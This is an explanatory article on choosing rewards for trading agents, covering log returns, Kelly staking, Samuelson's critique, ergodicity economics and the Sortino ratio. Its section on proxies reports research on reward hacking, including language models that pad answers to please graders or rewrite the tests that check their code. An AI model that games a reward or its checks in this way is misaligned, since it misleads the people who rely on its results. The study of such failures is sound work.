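# Reward functions for trading agents: log returns, the Sortino ratio and what investors want

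## How a trading agent gets its objective

A trading agent is a program that decides what to buy and sell, and in what amounts. Many such agents use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have applied the method to splitting up large orders, rebalancing portfolios, hedging options and quoting prices as a market maker. In each of these uses, a person has to choose the reward. An investor may want a comfortable retirement or protection from a crash, but neither can be measured at the end of each trading day. The designer therefore picks something measurable to stand in for the investor's goal, and that choice determines much of the agent's behaviour.

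### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025), a guide for investment managers, illustrates reinforcement learning with an agent that has to sell 100,000 shares within an hour. The state is what the agent observes at a given moment: the shares left to sell, the current price, the gap between buying and selling quotes, and the minutes remaining. The action is the number of shares to sell now. The reward is the price received, minus a penalty for pushing the price down and another for the risk of still holding shares. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. The agent tries selling faster and slower, and training shifts the policy towards whatever brought more reward.

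What training maximises is a total over time, not the next reward alone:

E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes under a given policy, R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Even when γ is 0.99, if each step lasts a minute, a reward one full US trading day (390 minutes) away counts for only about 2% as much as an immediate one.

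The formula includes the average reward but not the spread around it. A standard agent is therefore indifferent between a certain reward of 5 and a coin flip between 0 and 10. Few investors are indifferent to that choice, so any dislike of risk has to be built into the reward or the learning algorithm.

### Simple and log returns

Most trading rewards start from a return, the relative change in a price or wealth over a period. Finance has two definitions of it. The simple return is the change divided by the starting value. The log return is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the end value to the starting value.

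If a portfolio goes from 100 to 125 and back to 100, its simple returns are +25% and −20%, which sum to +5% although the investor has gained nothing. Its log returns are +0.223 and −0.223, which sum to zero. Dorfleitner explains in *Why the return notion matters* that log returns add up over time, while simple returns add up across the holdings in a portfolio. An investor who puts half the money in a share that rises 25% and half in one that falls 20% earns 2.5%, the average of the two simple returns. The two log returns average zero, which is wrong for that portfolio.

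Simple and log returns are nearly equal for small moves (a 2% gain is a log return of 0.0198), but they are not interchangeable over many periods. Hudson and Gregoriou show in *Calculating and comparing security returns is harder than you think* that the average log return is lower than the average simple return by an amount related to the variance. In the example, the average log return is zero and the average simple return is 2.5%. A designer who chooses one definition over the other is therefore also choosing how the agent treats risk, perhaps without noticing.

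### From an investor's goals to a policy

An investor's goals go through several translations before they shape how an agent trades. A utility function expresses the goals as a score for each level of wealth. An analyst can compute a performance measure, such as the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns), from a track record. A per-step reward splits this measure into amounts the agent receives as it trades, and training turns the reward into a policy.

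Finance theory usually begins with final wealth. Halperin and colleagues call a strategy optimal if it maximises the average utility of wealth at the end of the period. They rely on a 1944 result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. The theorem doesn't specify which outcomes the function should score, and scoring only final wealth leaves out what happens before the end of the period. Suppose a couple will need a house deposit in year five of a ten-year plan. Two portfolios that finish the decade at the same value get the same utility, even if one had halved by year five.

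Replacing utility with a performance measure can lose more of what the investor wants. A common measure is the average of final wealth minus κ/2 times its variance, where κ sets how heavily risk counts. For a broad class of return distributions, including the normal, maximising this score is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Outside that class the score can be badly misleading, because variance penalises gains as well as losses. Suppose the investor is offered a free option that pays $100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. Accepting it raises the average by 1 and the variance by 99. With κ at 0.1 the score falls by almost 4, so an agent maximising it would refuse the option even though it cannot lose money. The Sortino ratio, which counts only shortfalls as risk, is one response to this defect.

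Training an agent on the mean-variance score requires dividing the score into rewards for each step. In 2017, Ritter proposed rewarding the agent after each step with the change in wealth minus κ/2 times the squared difference between that change and its estimated average. The sum of these rewards over many steps approximates the score if γ is close to 1 and returns in different periods are independent. Suppose a strategy gains or loses $1 with equal probability in each of two periods. The variance of the total is 2 if the outcomes are independent and 4 if the second always repeats the first, but the average reward is the same in both cases. An agent that follows trends can therefore take more risk than its reward reflects.

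*TT-DAC-PS* (2026), which describes an agent that sells orders, makes a different mistake at the same point. It combines the cost and risk of the unsold shares into a score and sets the reward at each step to the proportional fall in that score. This makes rewards comparable across securities, but proportional falls do not add up to the total fall. An agent earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if the score goes from 100 to 50 to 25, but only 0.75 if it drops straight to 25 and stays there. Without discounting, the reward therefore favours a slower fall to the same score.

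Some changes to a reward are harmless. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) rewards a trading agent with its own log return minus the market's, so an agent that loses 20% while the market loses 30% still receives a positive reward of 0.13. Because the agent has no influence on the market's return, the subtraction takes the same amount from every policy and leaves their order unchanged. It also removes noise, which makes learning easier. The paper then selects the saved version of the agent with the highest Sharpe ratio on validation data, so a second objective determines the final choice.

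Per-step rewards also cannot express every goal. The reward hypothesis holds that a sum of rewards can capture any goal, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, specify the requirements a goal must meet for this to hold. Risk aversion is a common reason that a goal fails to meet them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider a designer who starts with one reward and wants the agent to be cautious about its total, for instance to prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. They prove that, in general, no new reward based on the same states and actions ranks all policies as the standard risk-averse utility functions would.

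The proof keeps the set of states fixed, so the designer of a trading agent can avoid its conclusion by including current wealth in the state and rewarding each step with the change in the utility of wealth. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of final wealth minus that of initial wealth, which is the intended objective. Log returns are the special case in which utility is the logarithm of wealth.

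A sound reward can still produce a poor policy. Halperin and colleagues describe an agent that trained for ten million steps on a simulated asset whose price kept drifting back to a fixed level, so anyone who spotted the pattern was almost guaranteed a profit. The agent made money over 5,000 new periods, but the profit chart didn't show that its learned values were inconsistent. A trader who buys 100 shares at some price below the fixed level should buy at least 100 at any lower price, and trades should be similarly consistent across all prices. At high prices, the agent's preferred trade instead flipped back and forth, because the algorithm estimated the value of each combination of price, holding and trade separately and had seen some combinations too rarely.

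Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning*, built an audit that separates errors in the reward from errors in learning. In nine simulated markets, their approach cut the distance between the learned and the intended policy by 59.2%, compared with a matched network trained on a short-sighted reward. On 432 months of returns for US industry portfolios, reward calibration preserved the intended balance of mean and variance but did not improve realised investment performance. Preserving an objective does not ensure that it is a good one or that future returns and risks are estimated well.

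### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that an agent maximises in place of what its owner wants. The Sharpe ratio and daily profit are both proxies. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without achieving what the owner wanted. The term doesn't imply that the agent intends this, since ordinary training can produce it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition of reward hacking and lists algorithmic trading among the uses where it could be catastrophic. A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. Rewarding the robot for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no switch from one set of rooms to another raises that reward and lowers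 the number of clean rooms. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because the proxy then ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

Very few proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two ranks all policies equally. The test is deliberately strict, because a proxy fails if any change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true objective, even though a given training run may never find that change.

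In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game). They trained agents of varying capability on each proxy and measured the true objective separately. The true objective suffered in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. In one traffic task, the proxy rewarded high average speed, though the aim was short commutes. Small networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a highway, but larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether, which kept the highway fast and left those passengers stuck. In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true objective were positively correlated, even for the trained agents. A strong correlation between a trading reward and the investor's aim in past data is therefore only weak evidence that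 the reward is safe to train on.

Pan and colleagues sorted their proxies into three kinds, which carry over to finance:

- **Wrong weights.** The proxy includes the right concerns but misjudges their importance. If the share-selling agent's penalty for unsold stock is too small, it will sell slowly to get better prices and sit on a large position while the market moves. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, combine four measures of return and risk with adjustable weights, on the grounds that a single measure can encourage reward hacking. That guards against leaving a concern out, but someone still has to set the weights. Nor can weights express every preference. Skalse and Abate show that no fixed weighting reproduces the full ranking of policies implied by a rule such as "maximise return as long as expected losses stay under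 a limit", except in degenerate cases.
- **Wrong concept.** The proxy measures something related to the goal. In *Quantum Reinforcement Learning Trading Agent for Sector Rotation* (2025), agents in the Taiwanese stock market earned reward for picking sectors that would later rank near the top by share of capital. The quantum-enhanced models collected the most reward in training, then trailed conventional ones in backtests (tests on past prices) on both cumulative return and Sharpe ratio. The proxy contained nothing about volatility or the size of losses. Overfitting probably contributed as well, so the case is not a clean one.
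- **Wrong scope.** The proxy measures the right thing over too narrow a range. Halperin and colleagues warn that rewarding single-period profit can lead to excessive risk-taking. An agent with such a reward might build up a position too large to sell without moving the price. The paper profit arrives today and the cost of getting out falls in a period that the reward does not cover.

Much of the newer research on reward hacking concerns large language models. Examples include padding answers to please a grader and rewriting the tests that check a program. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that applies equally well to trading. A score reduces many concerns to one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score, and training tends to favour whichever is easiest to produce. For example, two funds with identical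 Sharpe ratios may be taking quite different risks.

### A bet for comparing objectives

In a real market it is hard to tell whether a bad result came from the reward, the training or luck. These causes are much easier to separate in a coin-toss game like the one in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026). The agent starts with a wealth of 100 and, before each toss, chooses a share f of its current wealth to stake, from 0 to 1. The rest stays in cash and earns nothing. Heads and tails are equally likely. Heads pays 50% of the stake and tails costs 40% of it, so a wealth of W becomes either W(1 + 0.5f) or W(1 − 0.4f). An agent that stakes a fifth of its initial 100 will have 110 or 92 after the first toss.

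The odds never change, trading is free and there is no price to forecast. The state is the agent's wealth and the action is f, the share of that wealth it bets, so the designer only has to choose the reward. The Kelly fraction is the share that maximises the expected log return. Maximising a different reward can require a different share.

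## Log returns as the reward

Log returns are the default reward in TorchTrade, a software library for training trading agents. TorchTrade's *Reward Functions* recommends them as simple, stable and independent of scale: a 10% gain earns the same reward whether the account holds $100 or $1 million. It also lists as a drawback that log returns ignore risk. This is misleading because training an agent to accumulate log returns gives it a particular attitude to risk, even though the formula contains no separate penalty for risk.

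### Why log returns add up to log utility

Let Wₜ be wealth after step t. The reward for that step is ln(Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁), which equals ln Wₜ − ln Wₜ₋₁. Over n steps, every intermediate level of wealth enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

ln(W₁/W₀) + ln(W₂/W₁) + … + ln(Wₙ/Wₙ₋₁) = ln(Wₙ/W₀)

Because initial wealth W₀ is constant, an agent that maximises the expected undiscounted sum of log returns also maximises E[ln Wₙ], the expected utility of an investor whose utility is the log of final wealth. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) scores language models this way as they bet through a season of English football. The reward after each matchday is the change in the log of the bankroll, so the season's total is the log of the ratio of final to initial wealth.

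Log utility gives equal weight to equal proportional changes. Doubling wealth adds 0.69 and halving it subtracts 0.69, so a log investor is indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip with those two outcomes, even though the flip raises expected wealth by 25%. For small returns, the expected log return is roughly the average return minus half the variance, which is the mean-variance score with κ equal to 1, applied to returns.

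A designer can use logarithms in an agent's observations without adopting this attitude to risk, which comes from the reward. The agent in *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes its wealth as a logarithm, because returns then add up and the absolute level drops out, but it maximises a different utility function.

### Solving the coin-toss bet

In the coin-toss game, the agent stakes a share f of its wealth, heads pays 50% of the stake and tails costs 40% of it. Suppose first that the reward is profit, the change in wealth after each toss. These rewards add up to final wealth minus initial wealth. One toss multiplies expected wealth by

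½(1 + 0.5f) + ½(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.05f

This rises with f, so an agent that cannot borrow stakes everything on every toss. After 100 tosses, its mean wealth is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times its starting wealth.

The median is far below the mean. With f = 1, heads multiplies wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6, and the order of the tosses doesn't matter. The median run has 50 heads and 50 tails, which leaves (1.5 × 0.6)⁵⁰ = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5% of the initial wealth. For an agent that starts with 100, the mean final wealth is about 13,150 and the median is 0.52. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that, with the same coin, almost all players end with negligible wealth and a few become rich enough to dominate the average. More than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which are about one run in 62,000.

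Rewarding the agent with simple returns leads to the same policy. The average simple return is 0.05f per toss, so f = 1 again maximizes the expected reward. Over 100 tosses, the agent's simple returns add up to 500% on average, while the typical account loses 99.5% of its value.

Now let the reward be the log return. Its expected value per toss is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

The maximum lies where the derivative is zero:

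0.25/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.2/(1 − 0.4f)

Multiplying out gives 0.25 − 0.1f = 0.2 + 0.1f, so f = 0.25. This agrees with the usual formula for the Kelly fraction, which Grady and colleagues give as (rp − (1 − p))/r for a bet that wins r times the stake with probability p and otherwise loses all of it. Here only 40% of the stake is at risk, and a win pays 1.25 times that amount. The formula therefore gives 10% of wealth as the amount to risk, which means staking 25%.

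At that stake, heads multiplies wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so one of each multiplies it by 1.0125. The median outcome of 100 tosses is 50 heads and 50 tails, which multiplies wealth by 1.0125⁵⁰, or about 1.86. The table compares four fixed stakes after 100 tosses, with wealth as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Stake f | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
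| 1 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 1.00 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 3.46 | 1.86 | 69% |
| 0.125 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 82% |

Median growth falls to zero at f = 0.5, twice the Kelly fraction. Beyond that point, staking more on a favourable coin makes the typical player poorer. The log maximiser gives up nearly all of the profit maximiser's mean to raise the median, and still has a 31% chance of losing money over 100 tosses.

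### What discounting changes

The sum of log returns equals the log of final over initial wealth only without discounting. Reinforcement learning usually discounts: the standard objective, as in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), has γ below 1 and no final step. Writing Lₜ for ln Wₜ and collecting the terms for each date gives

(L₁ − L₀) + γ(L₂ − L₁) + γ²(L₃ − L₂) + … = (1 − γ)(L₁ + γL₂ + γ²L₃ + …) − L₀

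provided that γᵗLₜ shrinks to zero, as it does in the coin-toss game. The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. They are also the probabilities that a game ends after the first, second or third step if it has a chance of 1 − γ of stopping after every step. A discounted agent therefore maximises expected log wealth at a random end date that follows a geometric distribution.

The average end date is 1/(1 − γ) steps away. If γ is 0.99, the average is 100 steps, with a 50% chance of ending within the first 69. If each step is a trading day, the agent behaves as though the investor will cash out in about five months on average. For an average of 30 years, γ would have to be about 0.99987.

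In the coin-toss game, the best stake is 0.25 for every discount factor γ, because the expected log return of a toss depends only on the share staked on that toss. Discounting matters when an action's costs and benefits arrive at different times. Suppose entering a position costs a log return of 1% today and the position then earns 0.1% a day indefinitely, starting today. The discounted gain is 0.1%/(1 − γ), so the agent enters only if γ is above 0.9. Profit rewards are more sensitive to γ. The all-in agent's expected profit grows by 5% per toss, so its discounted total is infinite once γ reaches 1/1.05, or about 0.952.

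The discount factor also doesn't represent when the investor wants to spend. The economist Paul Samuelson modelled the timing of spending in 1969 with an investor who withdraws money over time and maximises the discounted utility of spending it. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, lists this as a separate approach from maximising expected log wealth.

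### Wealth near zero

The logarithm of wealth falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so a true log maximiser refuses any bet with a positive chance of total loss, however small the chance or large the prize. The coin-toss game doesn't test this without leverage, because even an agent that bets everything keeps 60% of its wealth after tails. With leverage at f = 2.5, a single tails would wipe out the account.

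Training algorithms cannot work with infinite rewards, so designers set a floor. TorchTrade gives a bankrupt agent a reward of −10, the log return of an account that shrinks to 0.0045% of its previous value. Because this penalty is finite, an agent on the last step of an episode would accept up to a 6.5% chance of bankruptcy in exchange for otherwise doubling its wealth (0.935 × 0.69 roughly equals 0.065 × 10). With the floor, the total reward also no longer always reflects final wealth. An account that shrinks to 0.001% of its initial value in small steps collects −11.5 in total, which is worse than the −10 for going bankrupt at the first step.

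Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, use a smoother floor when they train language-model agents on trading and other tasks where the aim is to build wealth. The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm scores every attempt against the group. With X as an attempt's final wealth divided by its initial wealth, the score is

(1/β) × (X^β / (group average of X^β) − 1)

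The score never falls below −1/β. As β approaches 0, it becomes the attempt's log return minus the group average, which is Kelly's objective. At β = 1, it becomes the attempt's wealth relative to the group average, which is risk-neutral. Zarov and colleagues set β to 0.258, so the worst possible score is about −3.9 before rescaling. These scores ranked attempts almost as log returns would, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

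The change still alters the objective. For large groups, maximising this score amounts to maximising a power utility function with ρ of about 0.74, which is less risk-averse than the logarithm. In the coin-toss game, it would raise the best stake from 0.25 to about 0.34.

### Kelly's argument for the logarithm

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy wire and can still bet at even odds. If each tip is right with probability q, betting everything every time maximises expected wealth. Kelly objected that a gambler who kept doing this would eventually go broke with probability one. Staking a fraction 2q − 1 of current wealth, or 20% if the tips are right 60% of the time, gives the fastest long-run growth. A gambler who does so will, with probability one, eventually overtake anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and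 stay ahead.

Kelly's reason for using logarithms was that log returns add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers brings their average close to its expected value. He denied that the choice had anything to do with how the gambler values money. The argument applies only if the gambler can reinvest winnings. Kelly gave the exception of a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week without reinvesting, and who should therefore maximise expected winnings. A trading desk that starts every day with the same capital and hands over its profits is in much the same position, so rewarding its agent with log returns would make the agent too cautious to maximise the desk's total profit over the long run.

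Kelly compared only gamblers who stake fixed fractions. The statistician Leo Breiman proved more general results in 1961. In Ziemba's summary of the theory, the log maximiser has the highest long-run growth rate and takes the least time to reach a sufficiently large target. The mathematician Edward Thorp used the rule in blackjack, then in trading mispriced warrants and convertible bonds. His success is evidence that the rule works for someone with a real advantage, but it doesn't show how much was due to the rule and how much to the advantage.

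### Samuelson's objection

In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big though years* (1979, reprinted 2011), Samuelson argues against maximising mean log wealth, though he accepts the mathematics behind it. He grants that as the number of plays grows, the probability that the log maximiser beats an investor with different risk preferences approaches one. But an investor may have a goal other than finishing ahead of someone else, and the probability of finishing ahead doesn't measure the size of the gap.

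After 100 coin tosses, the log maximiser has about a 96% chance of having more money than the all-in player. An investor who cares only about average wealth should still go all in, because the other 4% of runs include enormous wins. A more cautious investor may find the log maximiser's 31% chance of a loss too high. Samuelson concluded that only people with log utility should maximise long-run growth, an argument that *The backward art of investing money* restates. Kelly had conceded part of this in 1956, when he wrote that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune.

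The log strategy may need a very long horizon to outperform other strategies. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows that it can dominate after a moderate number of plays when risk is low, but can take far longer when risk is high. In the coin-toss game, staking 0.25 beats staking 0.125 in only 62% of 100-toss runs. Raising that to 95% takes about 3,500 tosses.

The other problem is that a longer horizon doesn't make investors with different utility functions agree. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) studies investors with power utility over long horizons. A single frequency of good and bad periods comes to dominate each investor's expected utility, and it is the typical frequency only under log utility. Investors less risk-averse than the log investor respond to an unrealistically favourable frequency, as the profit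 maximiser does to runs with 71 heads in 100, while more risk-averse investors respond to an unrealistically bad one.

Ziemba, who has long advocated Kelly's approach, accepts most of Samuelson's points. To illustrate them, he reports 1,000 simulated runs, each starting with wealth of 1,000 and consisting of 700 bets with a 14% advantage. Betting the full Kelly stake produced a median final wealth of 17,269, and 166 runs ended above 100,000. But 130 runs failed to finish ahead, and the worst ended with 18. Ziemba also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thinks it's fair to say that the log-maximising portfolio does better in the long run, but says this doesn't mean an investor with a finite life and upcoming expenses should hold it.

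Samuelson's argument is stronger for reward design, because Kelly's theorem describes what will happen to an agent's wealth, and the designer still needs to know whether the investor wants that outcome.

### Fractional stakes and estimation error

Many users of Kelly's rule stake only a fraction of what it prescribes. Under half Kelly, they bet half the full stake and keep the other half in cash. In Ziemba's simulation, this cut the median result from 17,269 to 8,043, but the number of runs that did not finish ahead fell from 130 to 46 and the worst result rose from 18 to 145. In the coin-toss game, half Kelly keeps three-quarters of the growth rate.

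Ziemba points out that, for investments with lognormal returns, an investor with the utility function −1/W would choose half Kelly. That investor would also stake almost exactly 0.125 in the coin-toss game. Defending half Kelly as safer therefore concedes Samuelson's point, because it replaces log utility with a more cautious utility function.

Estimation error gives even a log investor a reason to stake less. Suppose the agent knows the payoffs in the coin-toss game but has to estimate the chance of heads from 100 past tosses. About 14% of the time, it will see 56 heads or more. If it sees 56 and uses 56% as the probability of heads, it computes a Kelly fraction of 0.52. Because the coin is fair, its median wealth then shrinks by 10% over the next 100 tosses, instead of growing by 86% at the correct stake. Halving the mistaken stake to 0.26 would give almost all of the best possible growth.

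Betting markets show what happens when the estimates are worse than the market's. For a gambler who spreads the whole bankroll across the outcomes in proportion to their estimated probabilities, Grady and colleagues give expected log growth as

(error of the market's probabilities) − (error of the gambler's probabilities)

where each error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a set of probabilities lies from the true ones. Growth is positive only if the gambler forecasts better than the market. In KellyBench, which they published in April 2026, all five language models in the main comparison forecast worse than the bookmakers on the bets they placed. All five lost money on average, by between 8% and 90%, and the bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% added to the difficulty.

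Poor staking made the results worse. Six of the 25 runs ended with nothing, and in seven the model wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it when placing bets. One of those models ended a run when it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a statistical model, had handled the same risks by staking a fraction of the Kelly amount and limiting bets large enough to move the odds.

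An agent trained on log returns is exposed to this error even if it never computes a Kelly fraction. It learns how much to stake from a finite price history, and the reward does not lower the stake when that history is short or unusually favourable.

### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters has tried to justify the logarithm without appealing to taste. A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its expected value across all possible outcomes. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) uses the same coin toss, with everything at stake, to show that wealth is not ergodic. Expected wealth rises by 5% per toss, but a single player loses about 5% per toss in the long run. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) explains that the log return is ergodic when wealth grows by multiplication, so its expected value equals the average log return a single player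 gets over time.

Peters concludes that people should maximise the growth rate of their wealth. This is the change in log wealth when gains multiply, as with reinvested profits, and the change in wealth itself when they add, as with wages. On this view, someone who looks cautious may just be facing gambles whose gains multiply.

For a trading agent that reinvests, this leads to the same reward as log utility. Peters acknowledges that the two frameworks can produce identical equations, and *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* describes the growth criterion as mathematically equivalent to the log utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. The economist Roger Farmer argues against Peters in *The Peters Paradox* that a person with log utility would turn down the all-in bets, so standard theory easily explains a refusal.

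Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reject Peters's claim that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions, and it applies to a choice that one person makes once. No average over time has to exist. They also give an example in which maximising growth goes badly wrong. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes:

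- **Process A** divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent.
- **Process B** multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99% and otherwise by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. It leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%.

Almost everyone would choose B. But its expected growth per round, in powers of ten, is about 1 − 20 = −19, compared with −3 for A, so a growth maximiser would choose A, as would an agent with an unbounded log reward. With TorchTrade's floor of −10 for bankruptcy, the agent would choose B. The floor distorts log utility, but here it brings the agent closer to what people want.

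Peters cites *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* as evidence for his theory. In this experiment, a Copenhagen group had the same people make 312 choices between gambles that added or subtracted dollars and 312 between gambles that multiplied their wealth. The utility function that best fitted their choices was close to linear for the additive gambles and close to logarithmic for the multiplicative ones, as the theory predicts.

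Doctor and colleagues question the analysis because it treats each choice as if the participant received its outcome directly, when the experimenters applied only ten randomly chosen rounds from each set and kept final payments between $0 and about $560. Multiplicative gambles are also harder to assess, and people tend to avoid bets whose odds they can't work out. The shift in behaviour is consistent with growth maximisation, but the design doesn't rule out these other explanations.

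Doctor and colleagues also object that a growth rate leaves out the path wealth takes. People want to spend more while raising children, for example, and to avoid large temporary falls in income. This limit applies to every reward that adds up to the utility of final wealth, including log returns.

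## The Sortino ratio as the objective

A log-return reward has a fixed degree of caution. The Sortino ratio lets the investor set a target return and counts only returns below it as risk. It divides the average return minus the target by the downside deviation, which grows with the size and frequency of the shortfalls. Analysts mostly use the ratio to compare funds. When an agent maximises it and also chooses how much to bet, the target can lead the agent to borrow heavily or invest almost nothing.

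### From safety first to the Sortino ratio

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a safety-first rule for investors. As Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) describe it in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, the rule minimises the probability that final wealth falls below a chosen disaster level, provided that expected wealth is at least that high. It ignores how far wealth falls below that level, so finishing a dollar short counts the same as losing everything.

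In 1959, Harry Markowitz proposed semivariance, a measure of risk that does take the size of shortfalls into account. It averages squared deviations, as variance does, but counts every deviation above the mean (or above a chosen target) as zero. According to *The Sortino Ratio* (Kidd, 2012), Markowitz built his theory on variance because semivariance was too complex to calculate without computers. An analyst can work out the variance of any portfolio from one fixed table of variances and covariances. Semivariance generally has no such table, because the periods in which returns fall below the mean or target change with the portfolio (Cesarone, Corradini and Giunta, 2026, *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection*). In his 1990 Nobel lecture, Markowitz still called semivariance the more plausible measure of risk.

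Frank Sortino, of the Pension Research Institute, began looking for a better risk-adjusted measure in the early 1980s. According to the managed-futures website IASG, which summarises a guide by the hedge fund Red Rock Capital, the ratio first appeared in print in 1980 and Brian Rom named it after Sortino. The approach gained ground in the 1990s. Harlow (1991), in *Asset Allocation in a Downside-Risk Framework*, argued that downside measures match how investors perceive risk and include ordinary variance as a special case. Sortino published papers on measuring downside risk with Lee Price in 1994 and Hal Forsey in 1996. Sortino and Price thought using the safe rate as the target made the ratio less useful, because it was meant to measure performance against an investor's own goal.

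### Calculating the ratio

For returns r₁ to rₙ and a target return T,

downside deviation = √[(1/n) × Σ min(rᵢ − T, 0)²]

Sortino ratio = (average return − T) / downside deviation

IASG gives an example with a target of 0 and eight annual returns: 17%, 15%, 23%, −5%, 12%, 9%, 13% and −4%. The average is 10%. Two years are below the target, and their squared shortfalls are 25 and 16. Dividing their sum, 41, by all eight years gives 5.125. The square root of that is the downside deviation, 2.26%. The Sortino ratio is 10/2.26, or 4.42.

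The six good years add nothing to the sum, but the sum is still divided by all eight years. A common error is to divide by the two losing years instead, which doubles the downside deviation to 4.53% and halves the ratio to 2.21. Another error, which IASG reports seeing most often, is to take the standard deviation of the negative returns. This measures how far −5% and −4% are from each other rather than from the target, and gives a deviation of 0.5% and a ratio of 20.

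Averaging over losing periods alone ignores how often losses occur. A fund that misses its target by 10% in one year out of four has a correct downside deviation of 5%, and a fund that misses by 10% every year has one of 10%. The faulty formula gives 10% for both. It is even worse as an objective, because an agent can improve its score by adding small losses. If the 9% year in the example becomes a loss of 0.1%, the correct ratio falls from 4.42 to 3.91, but the faulty one rises from 2.21 to 2.40 because the tiny loss lowers the average squared loss.

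Papers published in 2026 use both versions. *Factor-Based Conditional Diffusion Model for Contextual Portfolio Optimization* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) computes downside deviation over every trading day, while *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* computes it only over periods with a negative excess return. This difference seems to affect their results. If returns are symmetric around a mean close to the target, the correct downside deviation is about the standard deviation divided by √2, so the Sortino ratio should be about 1.4 times the Sharpe ratio. One version of Gao and colleagues' method has a Sharpe ratio of 0.099 and a Sortino ratio of 0.146 before trading costs. The recursive-utility agent's Sharpe and Sortino ratios are almost equal, at 2.07 and 2.11. The second paper also annualises its ratios, while the first reports daily ones, so their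 Sortino ratios are not comparable as printed.

The Sortino ratio also depends on the length of the period over which returns are measured. Kidd reports an example from Amelia Hopkins, who uses the ratio to evaluate hedge funds. For the S&P 500 from 2001 to 2010 and a target of 5% a year, monthly returns give a downside deviation of 3.71%, or 12.84% when annualised by multiplying by √12. Hopkins considers this multiplication questionable for downside deviation, although analytical software uses it. Annual returns give a very different figure, based on only four years below the target. A designer who switches an agent from daily to hourly steps therefore changes its objective, even after converting the target to an hourly rate.

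### Why investors like it

Suppose the best of the eight years had returned 63% instead of 23%. The average would rise to 15% and the shortfalls would stay the same, so the Sortino ratio would rise from 4.42 to 6.63. With a safe rate of zero, the Sharpe ratio would fall from 1.02 to 0.71, because the larger gain raises the standard deviation proportionally more than the average. A fund manager could improve that Sharpe ratio by giving up most of the best year's profit. IASG makes this point about trend-following funds, whose returns include occasional large gains.

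The Sortino ratio also does not penalize the free option that a mean-variance agent would refuse. With a target return of zero, the option never falls short, so its downside deviation is zero.

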